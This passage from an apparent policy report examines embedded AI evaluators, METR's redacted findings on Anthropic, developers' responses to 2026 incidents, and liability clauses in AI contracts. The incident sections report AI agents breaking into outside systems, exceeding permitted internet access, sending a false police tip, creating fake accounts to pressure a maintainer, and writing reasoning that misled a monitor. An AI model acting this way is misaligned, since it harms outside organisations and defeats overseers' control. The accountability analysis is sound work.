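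OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three agreements whose public terms are most detailed. The Apollo column relies on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on statements that Mowshowitz quotes. The last column relies on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

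| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
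| Scope | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Veto over the report | None | None reported | None; Transluce has editorial control |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
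| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | What access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before Apollo's own pilot, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It said that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose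 much earlier in development. Apollo presumably thought that limited access was better than none. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, but not switch to another one. The two have also agreed in principle on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will instead produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

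Transluce, like METR, accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but OpenAI could also use its right of approval to keep out a tough investigator. If Transluce disputes a redaction or a refusal of access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full findings, including those on internal models. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it examines, but the decision on any appeal stays within OpenAI.

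Under one of its conditions, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish candid accounts from people like Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused.

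OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a security flaw the company has not yet fixed, but a finding about a model could lose much of its value if it appeared after the model's release.

Little is public about how either company could end an agreement early. OpenAI's pilots expire within months anyway, so it could drop an unwelcome evaluator by not renewing. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

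### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives an early indication of how such an agreement works, although most of it preceded the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

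METR published two reports on 5 November. The longer one is about how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters because a sharp acceleration would leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

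The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores. Its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

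Readers cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

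The shorter report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had written two versions of that risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares them:

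- The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was, so a reader could easily have pictured a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR could correct this impression only because it had access to the private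 version and the right to publish.

So the lack of a veto made a real difference. METR had also publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report.

A right to publish helps less if the company stops an inquiry before it produces a finding. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion by then. METR disclosed the cancellation, so readers know that the question remains unanswered.

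### METR's independence and size

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, had criticized the arrangement before it began, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

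Funding can also compromise an auditor's independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and Gyges considers millions of dollars' worth of tokens hard to reconcile with independence. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, which was funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if there was no such understanding, METR has a reason to avoid offending people who fund this kind of work and also own part of Anthropic.

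Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The August to October assessment supports this, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. If METR placed six people at each of five developers, it would have about five employees left for everything else.

Finally, Gyges points out that bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. Anthropic can send METR away.

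METR has addressed some of these concerns by disclosing its conflicts of interest, which lets readers give its conclusions less weight but does not remove the conflicts. Its November report disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

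An earlier METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei later compared evaluators such as METR to bank supervisors.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criterion as far as direct payments go. The operational criterion is harder to meet for anyone who works in the company's offices, uses its equipment, and analyses its data with free tokens.

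Gyges is most persuasive on staffing and on Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. The stronger claim, that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all, fits less well with what METR published two months later. METR drew attention to the gap between the public and private risk reports, which an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done. But this shows only that METR will publish some unwelcome findings, and outsiders cannot tell how many others it softened or never pursued.

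### Evidence that readers cannot inspect

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra concludes that evaluators should behave more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity in September, before the redacted report appeared.

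Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast development, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, readers can't easily tell whether the evaluator was careful or just friendly to the developer.

Cotra says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to this ideal but fell short. METR published its methods but not its code or prompts, though Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. The same is not true of the November report on Anthropic, because much of the evidence behind its conclusions is missing.

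Anthropic says in its defence that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says it gives evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence and reasoned conclusions in place of the full record. This argument is serious when the information concerns how to develop AI faster, because publishing it could speed up rivals and so increase the danger that METR was measuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He also thinks Congress should demand to see the full version.

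The same redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell how far it serves each purpose. A possible compromise is to show the evidence in confidence to someone other than the evaluator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that public disclosure of the sensitive material could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He noted that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had called the findings serious.

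Anthropic's stated objection does not fully answer Byrne's second request. A committee could leak, but so could METR's staff, and Anthropic accepted that risk.

### Changing who pays, chooses and checks

Developers could give up some of this control by borrowing from the Gujarat system. Instead of paying or equipping their own evaluators, they could contribute to a common fund that pays each evaluator a fixed fee. Suppose five developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion, and each has two audits a year at $2 million per audit. The total cost of $20 million would be 0.02% of their revenue, so money should not be the main obstacle. The developers would need to commit funding for several years, since otherwise they could cut it after a run of bad reports.

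A common fund would let evaluators buy computing and hire more people without asking a particular company or its investors for help. It would not give them access, or by itself stop a developer from choosing the friendliest evaluator.

To keep developers from choosing their own evaluators, a third party would have to assign them. A developer could object to a person over security or conflicts of interest, but the third party would decide. OpenAI now decides for itself which people from Transluce to accept. With so few qualified organisations, random assignment would often produce the evaluator the developer would have chosen anyway, and excluding everyone with friends at the company might leave nobody. Assignment will therefore become more useful as the profession grows.

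Back-checks could start sooner, with a second team repeating a random sample of METR's analyses on the same confidential data while METR is still working at a developer. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For example, a developer's board could have someone disconnect a harmless test service from monitoring and see whether the evaluator reported it. This would test the evaluator's skill and candour together, though an evaluator who reports a planted fault might still play down a real one that embarrasses the company.

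An audit standards board could oversee all of this. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of American listed companies under a private non-profit body, which decides who may audit, investigates their work and sets fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Such a body could also settle disputes over redactions. Its staff would read the full report, then publish a statement on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. This would be less open than Cotra wants, but readers would no longer have to rely on a single evaluator's account.

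Such a board would need staff who understand frontier AI, and developers would compete to hire them. It would also have little power over a company that could leave at any time. When Congress adopted safeguards for accountants in 2002, it did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for this. Auditors in Gujarat had to rotate and still filed false reports, which suggests that rotation would have done little by itself.

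Developers could make it harder for themselves to dismiss an auditor quietly, without waiting for a board. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the previous one. An agreement with an embedded evaluator could require the same disclosures and several months' notice, and give the evaluator the right to publish unfinished work. The developer could still end the arrangement, but investors, legislators and the next evaluator would know why. Legislators could go further and take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Illinois did not do this when it made yearly audits compulsory from 2028.

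## What a developer does after its model causes harm

Auditors and evaluators try to find faults before anyone gets hurt. When they miss one, the developer usually holds the logs, and the people affected may not know that a model was involved, or that anything happened at all. What they learn depends largely on how the developer responds. An accountable response has eight steps:

1. Detect the harm, ideally before the people affected do.
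2. Contain it by stopping the model and closing the route it used.
3. Tell the people affected.
4. Investigate the causes without losing evidence.
5. Repair the damage, for instance by replacing stolen passwords and restoring deleted records.
6. Compensate people for losses that repair cannot undo.
7. Publish an account that others can learn from.
8. Check that the fix works.

In October 2026 three American agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant steps nobody asked for and bypasses its operator's controls. An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find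 the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

### The incidents of 2026

The table covers incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, all during testing or other internal work. The first row follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the second follows Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The dates for the police tip come partly from ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), and those for the visa forms from Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

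| Incident | Who found it | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 10 July | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, after a security alert on 19 July | 9 days at OpenAI | 2 days at most | Outline on 21 July, full report on 26 August |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, the earliest in April | Anthropic, on 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days, but Anthropic could not at first reach one of the three | 30 July |
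| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder on 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | About 10 weeks | At least a week; Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 9 October |
| A Claude model submitted 20 US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | 4 to 5 months for the first | At least a week; Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October | 9 October, without naming the department |

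Neither company's accounts mention paying anyone. Meta has admitted to a testing incident of a similar kind.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute ran the test rather than the developer. In July it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had reported the case by 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned it, so the public learned of it within about two months.

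The institute controlled the test, Anthropic had trained the model, and each published an analysis in October. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, so a clearer warning in the instructions would probably not have been enough. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Missed warnings

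OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents using the internet in training runs where OpenAI had not allowed it. Under the later federal definition, this may already have been an incident. But the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what the team had seen. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the affected system, and OpenAI restarted its tests. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. Two days later they were using other people's Hugging Face accounts.

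OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

OpenAI has also changed its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

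OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old records, and two days later it found its first three cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day. The search missed some records that contained the January break-in. Staff found them in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

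The visa forms and the police tip came to light in late September. Anthropic rates them as much less severe, so they do not contradict its claim, but people outside the company may rate them differently. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

### Telling the people affected

The two organisations that Anthropic first reached in July had not noticed the break-ins. The Philadelphia police did not know about the model's tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The model had written that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page it was responding to contained no description. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on it.

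The police received notice 81 days after the tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew, so statutory deadlines, which generally run from discovery, would not have shortened that part of the delay. A developer that wants to give prompt notice has to search its logs regularly, and could publish how often it does so.

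Still, Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations in July and at least a week to contact the agencies in the autumn. It may have needed that time to work out which websites its models had used, but a short first message would have let the police check their own records while Anthropic continued its inquiry.

### Finding the cause and correcting the record

Publishing quickly can conflict with explaining the cause correctly. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic said the break-ins were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' alignment. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to real systems. On this account, the models attacked real companies because they mistook those companies for part of the exercise.

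On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When staff replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

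Anthropic also changed its account of the damage. In July it said that one model had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic was right to publish early, because other developers could then check their own tests, and to correct itself openly. It should have presented its view of the models' beliefs more cautiously. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and will let employees share confidential information with the investigators. That permission could prevent a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

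OpenAI faced more pressure to publish. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report appeared 33 days later. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day, so readers did not have to rely only on OpenAI's explanation.

### Repair, payment and proof that the fix works

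OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in and gave it access to models for strengthening its defences. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and the release of details for others to study. OpenAI published a detailed report, but its posts on the incident do not mention the $100 million.

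Anthropic said in July that it was working to repair the damage with the organisations it had reached. It did not name them, partly to protect them, so outsiders cannot ask them whether it paid for the work. Suppose a small company spends 300 hours, at $120 an hour, finding out what a model took and restoring its own records. The $36,000 bill would be trivial for a large developer but may be too small to justify a lawsuit. A developer could routinely offer to pay such bills without waiting for a court to decide who was legally responsible.

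A developer's fix also has to hold up when tested. After the July break-in, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some training. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents escaped again in September, less than a month after OpenAI published its report, and that the company paused training again. The second escape shows that the earlier improvements were not enough. Disclosing it and pausing training was still better than continuing until an outsider noticed.

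In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. Anthropic also found that monitors able to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it was misled by the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

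Before the false tip, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Afterwards, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The White House order

On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the visa forms and the police tip. It said all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the bodies involved, and to provide "remediation services to the affected entities and any harmed Americans".

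Officials called this process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that the officials did not say how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be. The task force's statement refers to an agreement with the leading developers and to national security but cites no law that creates the duty. It also does not define "immediately" or "incident", so a developer may not know whether it must report every form an agent submits by mistake.

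The order goes further than the voluntary pledges by naming the people affected as well as the government. It would have more effect if the task force said what remediation includes, because replacing a stolen password and paying for a week of lost work are both remedies but cost very different amounts.

### Why companies hesitate to disclose

Hoefer points out that the details other developers need from a candid report, such as what failed and when engineers knew, are also useful to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors. The non-profits that sued five developers in November cite past incidents in their complaint. The US Justice Department published guidance on 3 December. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the department expects companies to find and fix problems quickly but also promises to prosecute misconduct involving AI.

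Disclosure can also damage a company's reputation, and the most diligent company may suffer most, because a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic found the form submissions and reported them itself, and the White House publicly called them "fraudulent".

Security is a stronger reason for silence, at least for a while, because a detailed account can show attackers how to repeat a break-in or reveal a weakness that the affected organisation has not fixed. Anthropic gave this as one reason for leaving out names and details.

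Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost sales, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost $30 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $3 million, which makes it cheaper than disclosure. A government could reverse this by protecting companies that report, which might cut the cost of disclosure to $2 million. Alternatively, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators could raise the chance of exposure to 20%, and the expected cost of silence to $6 million. The chance of exposure matters a great deal because affected organisations may not detect an incident themselves, and several of those affected by Anthropic's models had noticed nothing.

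### What aviation and cybersecurity offer

American aviation has dealt with the same problem by having one agency collect reports of mistakes and another punish them. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report close calls in confidence to NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of its rules if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

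The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent more of them, and it cannot fine anyone. People suing for damages can use its investigators' factual findings as evidence, but not the board's report on the probable cause. Investigators can therefore speculate about causes without deciding a lawsuit, and injured people can still prove their case.

Near-miss reports would be valuable in AI because the same weakness can exist at several companies. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in late May, Anthropic might have searched its own test records weeks earlier. The October guidance provides channels for reporting near-misses to NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

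The White House task force is less suited to receiving candid reports than NASA is in aviation. One of its co-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take the developers that report to it to court for deceiving consumers. Confidentiality is also harder to provide. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might identify one from the incident alone. Candid reporting would therefore depend more on legal protection than it does in aviation.

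The government has begun to consider such protection. The task force recommended it in November (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). In early December, a presidential memo gave agencies a year to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by reducing companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still be responsible for dealing with an incident and preventing another, according to a South Korean news report (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*). It is unclear whether this protection would cover a case like the visa forms, since the State Department says nobody compromised its systems.

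Disclosure practices in cybersecurity also address the worry that publishing details will help attackers. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish later, often after 90 days or once a fix is available. OpenAI took the first of these steps when it told a supplier about flaws its agents had exploited. After an incident, a developer can likewise notify the affected organisation at once, publish an outline within days and hold back the dangerous details until others have fixed the flaw.

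Software companies also write "blameless" reviews, in which engineers explain their mistakes without fear of punishment so the company can fix the process that led to them. Anthropic says it took this approach in July. These reviews protect individual employees, but they should not excuse the company from repairing damage or paying for it.

Legal protection for companies needs a similar limit. Agencies could grant it only to a developer that has told the people affected and begun repairs. Otherwise a company could receive protection by reporting a break-in to the federal government without telling the owner of the system.

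## What developers' contracts disclaim and what they cover

An organisation whose systems a model breaks into may never have dealt with the model's developer, but the developer's customers have accepted terms that limit what they can claim. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the perspective of a consumer in the European Union, and notes that people often understand such contracts poorly and may be surprised by what they contain.

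### What customers agree to

A customer who takes a service "as is" accepts it with its faults. The developer gives no warranty (a promise about quality). It usually also refuses to pay for indirect losses, such as the customer's lost profits, and caps the total it will pay. Some contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them instead of a court. Most contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover claims that outsiders make against the other.

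The table compares five contracts for American customers: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's general terms (2026). A newer OpenAI business agreement, dated 1 January 2026, also excludes indirect damages, according to clauses quoted by ConductAtlas, an automated contract tracker.

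| Contract | Quality | Excluded losses | Cap | Disputes | Who indemnifies whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | "As is", no warranty | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is higher | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; no class actions | Business users cover OpenAI; individuals do not |
| OpenAI, businesses | "As is", except that the service will materially match its documentation | Indirect losses and lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Arbitration | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its apps, its content or its misuse of the service |
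| Anthropic, individuals | "As is", no warranty | All damages, direct and indirect | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is higher | Courts in San Francisco | The user covers any claim related to their use |
| Anthropic, businesses | "As is", no warranty of quality | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Arbitration; no class actions | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its inputs or prohibited uses |
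| Google, general terms | "As is", no warranty | Indirect losses, lost profits, punitive damages | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is higher; no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Business users cover claims arising from their unlawful use or breach of the terms |

Someone who pays $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. Anthropic's cap matters only where it cannot legally exclude damages altogether.

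Microsoft and Meta have used similar terms. Microsoft's September 2023 consumer agreement limited what users of a free service could recover from the company to $10. Meta's 2024 licence for its downloadable Llama 3 models disclaimed all warranties and required users to cover third parties' claims against Meta arising from those users' use of the models.

Developers disclaimed quality in much the same way three years ago. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection all provided their services "as is". At the time, Anthropic also required business customers to indemnify it against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed the rules. It has since narrowed this requirement for businesses but still has a similar one for individuals, so on paper a person with a $20 subscription gives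 Anthropic a broader indemnity than a large company does.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make users responsible for what the company's personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf. Users must monitor their accounts and raise mistaken purchases with their bank or payment provider. Holding users responsible is reasonable when they give careless instructions, but harder to justify when an agent exceeds its instructions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it sent unauthorised emails. A user could argue that an agent does not act on her behalf when it does something she has forbidden, but OpenAI's terms do not settle this. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities for business customers to cover AI agents explicitly.

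Some clauses also discourage outside scrutiny. Google forbids users to jailbreak its models except in its own testing programmes, and OpenAI forbids them to bypass its safeguards. A researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour without permission could lose her account. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) examined how five developers' terms affect academic research and found substantial variation among them.

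### A $5 million error

Suppose the pharmacy chain has paid its developer $200,000 over the past year. After an update, the model starts to miss dangerous combinations of painkillers and blood thinners. The chain withdraws its app, pays injured customers $2 million and loses $3 million in profit, so the error costs it $5 million.

Under business terms like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the chain normally cannot claim the lost profit. The cap reduces the remaining $2 million to $200,000, which is 4% of the total loss. The chain may not get even that, because it bought the service "as is" and has to show that the developer broke a promise or legal duty. Under OpenAI's agreement, it could argue that the service did not match its documentation. It could also try to prove gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, which would lift the cap. If it cannot, it bears at least $4.8 million of the loss itself.

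The woman who suffered internal bleeding never agreed to the developer's terms, so the cap generally does not bind her. If she can prove negligence or a defective product, she can claim her full loss from the developer. If she had asked the free version of ChatGPT the same question, OpenAI could have argued that she had accepted arbitration and a limit of $100. Someone who never accepted a developer's terms can therefore have a stronger claim than a customer. However, the pharmacy's own terms might weaken her claim if they protect its suppliers, as OpenAI's consumer terms do for OpenAI's suppliers.

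Even if she wins against the developer, the pharmacy may have to pay. OpenAI's business customers promise to cover outsiders' claims related to the applications they build, and the cap does not apply to that promise. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay her $400,000, OpenAI could ask the pharmacy for the whole sum, even though the fault lay in the model. The pharmacy could resist, because courts in many American states require very clear wording before making one company pay for another's negligence.

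Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it includes claims related to users' inputs, and Anthropic might argue that a question typed into the app is an input. A version of Google's cloud contract for American government customers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, makes the customer cover claims arising from the customer's own materials or from prohibited uses.

Anthropic also requires deployers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This warning might help both companies defend against the woman's claim. But a medicines app is little use to customers if they must check every answer elsewhere.

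### Where the law overrides the contract

Developers limit their liability only as far as the law allows, and European consumer law allows much less than American law does. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, sets no liability cap for consumers and lets them sue in their local courts. The cap in its American terms still applies to anyone who uses the service for business.

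The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland still caps Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is higher. But Anthropic accepts that it cannot limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by barring manufacturers from using a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person under the directive. It does not cover a company's purely financial losses, so it would help the woman but not the pharmacy chain.

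California law governs Anthropic's and Google's American terms and OpenAI's consumer terms. It does not let a company use a contract to avoid liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that this rule also prevents contracts from capping damages for deliberate harm. American courts generally don't let manufacturers use disclaimers to escape product liability for physical injuries to consumers. That rule would help a ChatGPT user only if the court treated the model as a product.

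Business customers get less legal protection, because courts usually enforce liability caps between companies on the assumption that both sides could have negotiated. The Future of Life Institute objects that most deployers are small and probably cannot change a large developer's terms. A chain that spends millions might get a higher cap, but one that spends $200,000 may have to accept the standard contract.

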